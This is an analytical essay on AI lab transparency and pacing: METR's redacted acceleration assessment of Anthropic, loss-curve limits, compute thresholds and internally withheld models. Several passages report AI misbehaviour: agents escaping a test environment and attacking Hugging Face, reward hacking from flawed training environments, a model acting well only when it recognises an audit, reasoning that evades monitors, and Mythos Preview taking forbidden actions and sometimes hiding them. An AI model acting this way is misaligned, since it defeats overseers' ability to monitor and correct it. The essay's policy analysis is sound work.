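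In the invented example, the danger is 10 months away and 12 months of safety work remain. If capability researchers worked twice as fast, the danger would arrive in five months, and safety researchers would have to work 2.4 times as fast to be ready in time.

### The February review

METR had examined the same subject earlier in the year with much less evidence. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had already saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

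The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1%. Anthropic contacted the five people who initially chose a higher answer and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so.

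METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. It also objected to the wording of Anthropic's employee survey. Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to help rule the capability in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended a larger sample and an answer option for chances below 1%.

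METR's most important objection was that showing a model can't replace a researcher, as the survey tried to do, doesn't show that the risk is low. AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. METR suggested tracking other signs, such as how efficiently Anthropic's training methods use computing power. The November assessment took up this objection by measuring acceleration directly.

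METR shared a draft with Anthropic in April, and Anthropic planned to correct its report in response. METR then published two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that accounted for the expected changes. METR (2026) advised readers to use the first. This was a good decision, because otherwise Anthropic could have fixed its mistake about the survey without readers learning of it.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the February review but did neither, so readers can follow METR's reasoning point by point and disagree with it. By November METR had much better evidence, but readers could see a smaller share of it than in February.

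The access did reveal information that Anthropic had left out of its public account. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

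In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would have had little reason to suspect this.

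### What Anthropic removed

METR's disclosure rules allowed it to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything from the November assessment and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions.

These rules let readers give less weight to a conclusion when its supporting evidence is missing. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, so readers may know that something is missing without knowing what kind of evidence it was.

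| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | The benchmark trend and how it varies with METR's assumptions | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, and other evidence behind the estimate |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Some of what staff told METR, and the poll | Part of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations |
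| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of the bottlenecks |

Companies had removed much less from METR's earlier work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the text. Anthropic also cut passages from its own report on sabotage risk in 2025, and METR (2025) judged those cuts justified on balance.

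This doesn't show that Anthropic has become more secretive, because the November team had deeper access and so saw more that a company would want to hide. That team saw training measurements and forecasts, while Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report.

### Whether a reader can check the conclusion

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had set a higher standard than this in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepted that outside scientists would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argued that as far as possible they should not have to trust an evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions. They should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view, which would also let them tell good evaluators from bad or overly friendly ones.

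Readers of the November assessment can do this for the benchmark trend but not for much else. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to put it together. Outside scientists would have been most useful for this kind of evidence. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

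Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly. That may be true, but METR's overall estimate of 2 is close to the 1.9 from the public benchmarks, so the redacted evidence doesn't seem to have changed the central figure much. It may have given METR a reason to discount the lower results of 1.1 and 1.4. Readers who can't see that evidence have little basis for choosing between 1.4 and 2, and the difference is large. Two years of progress at the old pace would take about 17 months at 1.4 times that pace and 12 months at twice that pace.

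Anthropic, which has seen all the evidence, says it broadly agrees with METR. This gives the estimate some support, and the company has reasons to want both a higher and a lower figure. Faster progress impresses investors, but it also brings Anthropic closer to thresholds at which its own policies require more caution.

### Safety, Anthropic's lead or both

According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid speeding up its rivals. As with other withheld research, this could reflect concern about spillover or about losing customers, and Anthropic has given both reasons. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the company's head of UK and Ireland called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and added that it could accelerate other developers (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic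 co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, gave the same two reasons on X.

The redactions don't slow Anthropic itself, so they protect safety only to the extent that they keep rivals from learning things they could not soon have worked out themselves. It seems plausible that rivals would have learned such things from training measurements and from details of which work AI speeds up most. This is less plausible for the broad reasons why METR found no bottleneck, though a rival might use even a general description to decide where to invest.

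The redactions did little to weaken the signal to rivals and investors, who can still read that a leading developer has roughly doubled its pace, mostly thanks to AI, with no obvious obstacle ahead. News reports simplified the message further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development going about twice as fast as a year earlier, without mentioning that it applied to well-specified tasks. The published version therefore gave rivals much of the encouragement and gave governments a warning they could not fully check. I still count publication as a benefit, because officials could otherwise have relied on the more reassuring sentence in Anthropic's August report.

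METR is in the best position to judge the redactions because it has read what Anthropic removed. In 2025 it gave an opinion on whether redactions were justified. In November, as Brinsa points out, it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. An evaluator could also sort the removed material by whether publishing it would teach a rival a method, reveal only the company's commercial position, or mainly embarrass the company. Outsiders would then know how much of the missing evidence the safety argument applies to. They still would not know Anthropic's motive, because a training measurement can be both dangerous to share and commercially valuable.

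### Other ways to handle the evidence

Several evaluators could read the same material and write down their conclusions separately before comparing them. If one estimated 1.3 and another 3, readers would learn how ambiguous the hidden evidence was. If they agreed, METR's judgement would deserve more trust, unless they had all worked from the same flawed data.

Anthropic has started to create the conditions for this. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that the METR team has six members, with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.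 This is an improvement on the February review, over which Anthropic held a veto. But evaluators who study different risks would not provide second opinions on acceleration, and a company without a veto can still redact.

**Delayed release** would let everyone check the evidence eventually. Anthropic and METR could agree on a date in advance, perhaps six or twelve months after the assessment, with exceptions for anything still dangerous. If Anthropic's progress really has doubled in pace, training details should lose their value to rivals sooner. The evidence would arrive too late to guide decisions about the current models, but readers could check whether METR had interpreted it well and decide how far to trust its next assessment. If Anthropic still refused after the agreed date to release information that its rivals had already discovered, preventing spillover would no longer be a convincing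 reason.

**Disclosure to governments only** is the option under most active discussion. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on November 27. White refused on December 4, accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked again for a copy, on a confidential basis and by December 11, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He argued that a case against publishing the report doesn't justify refusing to share it confidentially with a committee, and that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

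Byrne's argument is stronger. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so the report could accelerate rivals only if somebody leaked it. A leak is a real risk because committees have many members and staff, and Anthropic would have reason to ask for strict conditions. METR has shown that such conditions can exist by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation (METR, 2026).

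A committee would probably need technical help to interpret the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate because it tests the most capable models before release and has a strong relationship with Anthropic, as a minister stated in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But this relationship depends on the company's consent. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Mowshowitz favours compulsion and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

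Confidential disclosure would help officials more than outside safety researchers. Cotra argues that companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly through public documents, because sharing them privately is socially and legally difficult. These documents can also reveal a company's methods to rivals, but a company that withholds them for that reason may also stop rivals from learning how to work more safely. For an assessment like METR's, it is probably best to give a technically capable government body immediate access, then release the details publicly once they have lost most of their value.

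### What staff may tell an evaluator

All these arrangements depend on what evaluators can learn from a company's employees. METR's interviews at Anthropic helped it interpret numbers it could not have understood from the records alone. Employees may say much less if they aren't sure which answers could get them fired.

A dispute at OpenAI made this concern more pressing. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

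Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintained that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly right. A company can ask employees to work with an evaluator and still forbid them to share certain documents or use certain channels. An employee can break such a rule while trying to give the evaluator an accurate picture. To judge what happened, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed, but the information at issue is confidential.

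Whoever was right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they say. Evaluators can't easily notice what employees leave out, whereas METR can report that a passage was redacted. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing with evaluators in advance, in writing, on what staff may discuss and through which channels. They could also let evaluators talk to staff without a manager present, and send disagreements over sensitive material to someone outside the employee's chain of command.

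## Training-loss curves and proposals to slow frontier development

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Many people who build frontier models had asked for some form of pacing before METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue about how to measure a limit, and each published a record of its training progress, a kind of information that companies had normally kept secret.

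### Calls for a slower pace

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It saw little point in pausing alone, because a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that Anthropic thought was missing. Downes quotes that phrase second-hand in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

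*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement dated July 28, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies. It asks the American government for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. Someone who wanted to train the next model on schedule could sign it, which may help explain why so many people did.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called on developers to improve their models more slowly, although progress would "still seem fast". He did so partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favourably.

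### Rivals, China and motives

Chinese developers are the rivals least likely to join an American slowdown. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American developer worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their present speed, a lead of that size would last 12 to 24 months. It would last longer if Chinese developers depend on ideas or training data from American models, since those would also arrive more slowly. Chinese competition therefore limits how long American developers could slow down alone, but it is not a reason to reject every slowdown.

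Anthropic's June position depends on others slowing down verifiably, but a company can release products at a steady rate while it trains much stronger models for its own use. Outsiders who watch only the releases would not notice. Any agreement therefore needs a quantity that someone can measure inside each company or observe from outside.

Some critics distrust the people making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself. At the time, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position could gain from a rule that slowed everyone equally, because it would stay in front. This is a good reason to want somebody else to write the rule, but it doesn't affect whether the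 rule is needed. A limit on models' capabilities, unlike a limit on their rate of improvement, would stop the leader first and let the others catch up.

Downes questioned whether Amodei's measures would address the danger Amodei described. OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment, and better containment would have helped at any speed of development. Slowing down reduces this kind of risk only if developers use the extra time to improve containment, monitoring and alignment.

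### Six weeks and fourteen days

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of Anthropic's model weights and the model's alignment, and no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

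Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The length of tasks the best models can complete, as measured by METR, now doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows by about 30% in six weeks. A competitor a few months behind would close a good part of the gap in that time. But a company can continue reinforcement learning on its existing models while pretraining is delayed, so its progress in capability may be set back by less than six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that Anthropic is giving up more than the delay alone, because it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety work.

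Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Suppose a developer finishes such a model every 45 days, and each makes research 10% faster than the one before. By using the older model for the first 14 days, the developer would lose a little over one day of progress in every 45, or about 3%. The waiting period would therefore barely slow development, as Amodei seems to accept in calling it a small first step. It is more useful as time for testing, because evaluators could find a serious problem before Anthropic uses the model to help build its successor.

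Amodei still described halting development as "infeasible and undesirable". The essay proposes legislation on five subjects: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last two need some measure of speed or capability, and OpenAI had offered one eight days earlier.

### OpenAI's curve

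On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should base shared safety standards on it. To calculate the loss, a developer gives the model a text it hasn't seen before. The model reads one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then:

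loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as it would be choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss, measured on code from its own codebase. GPT-4o scored 0.904, a perplexity of about 2.5 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, a perplexity of about 2.1, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732.

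The decline has been very uneven. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines, with a break in February 2026, to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

### How a loss limit would work

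Pachocki thinks new and surprising abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that other methods mostly put them to use. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Models may also become harder to audit at that level, because they will more often recognise that someone is testing or training them.

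The proposal is for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. A limit of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers agree on a text, a way to measure loss on it, and a level of loss they will not go below for now.
2. They also name a concrete safety milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.
3. Each developer measures its model during pretraining and stops before reaching the limit.
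4. When the developers have reached the milestone, they move to the next limit and the next milestone.

Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most benchmarks. It can also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Perhaps most usefully, a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own, while a benchmark score for the finished model is available only afterwards.

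There may not be much time to agree on a limit. At the pace Cotra and colleagues estimate, the loss of OpenAI's models would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, around February 2027, and to 0.68 by the end of March. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, reaching 0.70 would have taken almost a year and a half.

Choosing the level is also difficult because nobody knows which abilities appear at which loss. In a reply collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that no one had predicted where on the graph any particular capability would appear. If a dangerous ability appears at a loss of 0.71, a limit of 0.70 is too late. Pachocki's window is an extrapolation and does not show that models with a loss above it are safe.

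### Comparing one company's loss with another's

A common limit on loss also requires a common unit, and loss per token is not one, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. The first company's software splits the passage into 125 tokens, for a loss of 0.80 per token. The second's splits it into 160, for a loss of about 0.63. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue.

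Davidmanheim (2026) raised this problem on the day of Pachocki's post, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the distortion.

The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, which it doesn't want to share with rivals. A public text would soon end up in training data, where models could partly memorise it. An independent evaluator could test every company's models on a secret text, but only if the companies gave the evaluator access to their unreleased base models.

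Even OpenAI's own series may contain errors. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits its test text is small. He added that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer (the software that splits the text) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change happened long before February 2026, so it can't explain the recent acceleration.

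Mowshowitz thought each company's own trend was the most useful thing to see at first, and that making the numbers comparable across companies could wait. This is reasonable for public information, but a common limit would need comparable numbers. He called on Anthropic to publish its curve too, and to name a concrete alternative if it disliked loss as a measure. Anthropic did both four days later.

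### Why Anthropic objects to limits on loss alone

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, supported OpenAI's decision to share its data and its aim of finding shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. The most straightforward problem is that loss doesn't register what models gain from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post:

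| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the Claude figures are not comparable with the others. Within OpenAI's series, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may be capable too.

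This is a decisive objection to a rule based only on loss. Pachocki's proposal refers to "perplexity and other measurements", though, so it may not be an objection to what OpenAI had in mind. The examples also come from 2024 and early 2025, when companies made most of their progress through reinforcement learning while pretraining loss barely moved. Anthropic's more recent models look different:

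| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except for the August internal model, which scored slightly lower than Opus 5.5. A limit on loss would have stopped roughly the right models in 2026. However, seven models from one company are weak evidence, and both measures improve with time, so they would tend to agree even if neither affected the other. According to 机器之心, Cotra and colleagues also found that the scores of OpenAI's models on Epoch AI's index had not accelerated nearly as much as the loss, which is another reason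 for caution about converting one measure into the other.

Kaplan also worries that a limit would change how companies train. Near the end of pretraining, developers normally reduce the size of each adjustment to the network, which lowers the loss. A company could skip part of that step and make up for it later. It could also add other training objectives, or measure loss on text formatted differently from its training data. Any of these would raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To lower its score on a capabilities index, a company would have to sell a weaker product or misreport the result, and an auditor could more easily catch the misreporting.

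This could happen without deliberate cheating, because companies would have no reason to avoid choices that raised the loss. An evaluator could reduce the problem by finishing the training on a copy of the base model in a standard way before measuring. Kaplan's contrast is also weaker for models that a company never sells, because the company wouldn't lose customers over a low index score. Staff would still want an internal model to be good at their work, but it could be even if its official test used poor settings.

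### Is pretraining or reinforcement learning more dangerous?

The deepest disagreement is about which stage of training produces the danger. Kaplan argues that if developers can't improve pretraining, they will use smaller base models and much more intensive reinforcement learning. They might also move ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks with their own scoring. A scoring flaw in one environment can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want, and more intensive training makes the effect stronger. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

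Kaplan published scores from an automated alignment audit of four models as evidence that larger base models are safer. All four had gone through the same later training. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, with lower scores meaning less misaligned behaviour. Kaplan thinks a better base model generalises more reliably from alignment training.

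The comparison doesn't quite test Kaplan's claim. A proper test would need to compare two equally capable models, one with a small base and a lot of reinforcement learning and the other with a large base and less reinforcement learning, to see which behaved worse. Kaplan also calls the evidence preliminary, because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it might be in a test. A model that recognises an audit may behave well only during the audit, so Fable 5.2's score, the best in the series, may also be the least trustworthy.

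OpenAI's main concern, by contrast, is that monitors that read a model's reasoning will miss more as loss falls, because it has found that models can then do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this, and acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But the monitoring models also improve with better pretraining, and on balance Kaplan considers it riskier to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning free. Neither company has shown which risk is larger. Limiting both stages would avoid the choice, but would require a measure for each.

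### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other things to track:

- the model's capability after all its training, measured by something like Epoch AI's index;
- its ability to evade monitors, measured by tests designed for the purpose;
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much people are still involved.

Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having such evaluators. The plan also includes a waiting period, like the one Anthropic is trying, to give evaluators some days to test a new model before the company uses it in capability research.

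The list covers the danger better than loss does. A model that scores well on general benchmarks, evades monitors and does most of a company's research is much more worrying than one that predicts text well. But the list would be harder to turn into an agreement, because developers would have to settle several thresholds instead of one and decide what happens when a model crosses only some of them. The share of research that AI does is particularly unsuitable for a strict limit at present, because Anthropic's own measurement of it in September relied on Claude to grade Claude's contribution.

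Kaplan's proposal doesn't look like an attempt to put the burden on OpenAI. On the published scores, a limit on the capabilities index would stop Anthropic first, because Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4. That order is uncertain, though, since Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, and it has no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

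### What the curves tell governments and rivals

Before these posts, people who wanted a limit on frontier training had little basis for proposing a specific number. They can now discuss whether OpenAI should stop at 0.70, how soon it will get there, and what should happen before it does. Altman called OpenAI's post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Cotra described perplexity as a natural metric for limits under many kinds of agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, said that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic, which was true at the time.

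Anthropic's reply also disclosed some of the information that readers of METR's November assessment could not check, including index scores for unreleased models. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rose by 10.5 points from August to November. The released Claude Sonnet models rose by the same amount from June 2024 to February 2025, so the recent pace was nearly three times as fast. Each rate is based on only two endpoints, and one uses internal models while the other uses released ones. The result is still within the range that METR said would not surprise it.

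The curves don't reveal any training method, so spillover should be small. The signal effect could be larger, and Pachocki acknowledged that the curves give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". They show rivals that OpenAI's progress came mostly from training after pretraining until the end of 2025, and then from a sharp improvement in pretraining itself. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the post as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining still has room to improve. A competitor that had moved its computing power to reinforcement learning because it believed pretraining had stalled might now move some of it back.

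The curves also reveal models that nobody outside the company could test. In August, Anthropic had an internal model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which was still its strongest released model in December. The November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. A rival that had judged its position from public releases would learn that it was further behind than it thought. In the race model, such knowledge can discourage or encourage corner-cutting, depending on the gap. The two companies' best released models are three points apart, or about a month of progress at Anthropic's recent pace, which is close enough to cause concern. But Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding undeployed models makes mutual restraint harder. Since both companies say they want limits, the benefit of making restraint easier through disclosure probably outweighs the extra competitive pressure.

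In November, Anthropic removed evidence that "could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's assessment, and a month later it published its loss curve. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, strongly suspected that the unredacted assessment contained equivalent loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic changed its mind within a month about whether to make them public. OpenAI's disclosure may have reduced the competitive disadvantage of publishing, or Anthropic may have decided that a debate about limits justified publishing. Neither explanation suggests that the information was too dangerous to publish.

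Researchers outside the companies mostly welcomed the exchange. According to 机器之心, Elvis Saravia, a co-founder of the research group DAIR.AI, preferred it to vague reports about manipulated benchmarks but warned, as Kaplan had, that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Others called on Google to publish its curve too. A limit agreed only between OpenAI and Anthropic would leave Google free to overtake them both.

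### Frontier models trained with less computing than expected

On the same day, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. Outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. Kaplan attributes the low compute use to better algorithms, which have contributed more than extra computing to the recent growth in capability. A developer might stay at the frontier in future without any training run above 10²⁶ operations and without slowing its research.

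This is a problem for agreements that rely on counting the computation used in each training run. Counting is attractive because inspectors can do part of it from outside the data centres, which are large, use a great deal of electricity and need chips that only a few companies make. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need about 1.2 million days to complete 10²⁶ operations, so 10,000 such chips would take almost four months, which is difficult to hide. At 10²⁵ operations, the same chips would need only 12 days, and many more companies could complete the run without attracting attention.

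A fixed limit would also become weaker every year. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. The limit would have to fall at the same rate to keep out the same model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models, and Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but at the rate in this example, 10²⁵ would be as outdated in two years as 10²⁶ is now.

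Measuring computing power could still work if an agreement limited a company's total supply instead of individual training runs. Kaplan describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as the final training run. Inspectors can estimate a company's total supply without knowing how it uses each chip. A limit on the total would slow safety research along with other research, unless the agreement reserved part of the supply for safety work.

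The alternatives all require access to the inside of a company, because outsiders cannot determine a model's loss or index score from satellite photographs or electricity bills. Anthropic and OpenAI may accept evaluators with access similar to an employee's, but American and Chinese developers are unlikely to give that access to evaluators from the other country. The better measures of capability are therefore easier to use between companies in one country than between countries, where the objection about China is strongest.

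Every developer with a medium-sized cluster can also learn from the compute disclosure that the size of a single training run doesn't keep them from reaching the frontier. In the race model, adding competitors can raise the risk more than informing existing ones of their relative positions. The disclosure doesn't show how Anthropic trained such capable models with so little compute, and a newcomer would still need the algorithms and a large supply of compute for experiments. It could still lead investors to fund attempts that had looked hopeless. Legislators needed the same information, because without it they might have kept relying on a threshold that most of the year's Claude models never reached.

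## Models kept inside companies and what the law makes them disclose

Customers could not use several of the models on the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published. A company that keeps its best model to itself limits how many people can misuse it, but its own researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Most of the public disclosures the law requires are also due only when a company gives a model to someone else. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 without releasing it to the public.

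### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours testing an early version's alignment before letting most staff use it. Staff began using the model on February 24, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In tests, it found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected organisations, for defensive work.

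Anthropic withheld the model despite judging the catastrophic risks to be low. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing such risks, didn't require it to. The case for waiting was much stronger than when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 over hypothetical misuse, because Anthropic already had working exploits. But if no rule requires a company to withhold a model, it can reverse that decision at any time.

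The programme, called Project Glasswing, had eleven launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Google is one of Anthropic's main rivals, so at least one competitor had access that the public didn't. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work, which limited what a competitor could do with that access.

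### What Anthropic published about the model

Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, a model that hardly any of the card's readers could use. By nearly all of Anthropic's measures, it was the best-aligned model the company had trained. On rare occasions, though, Anthropic's models had taken actions they were clearly not allowed to take, and even more rarely they had seemed to hide those actions. Anthropic also admitted that it had discovered mistakes late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

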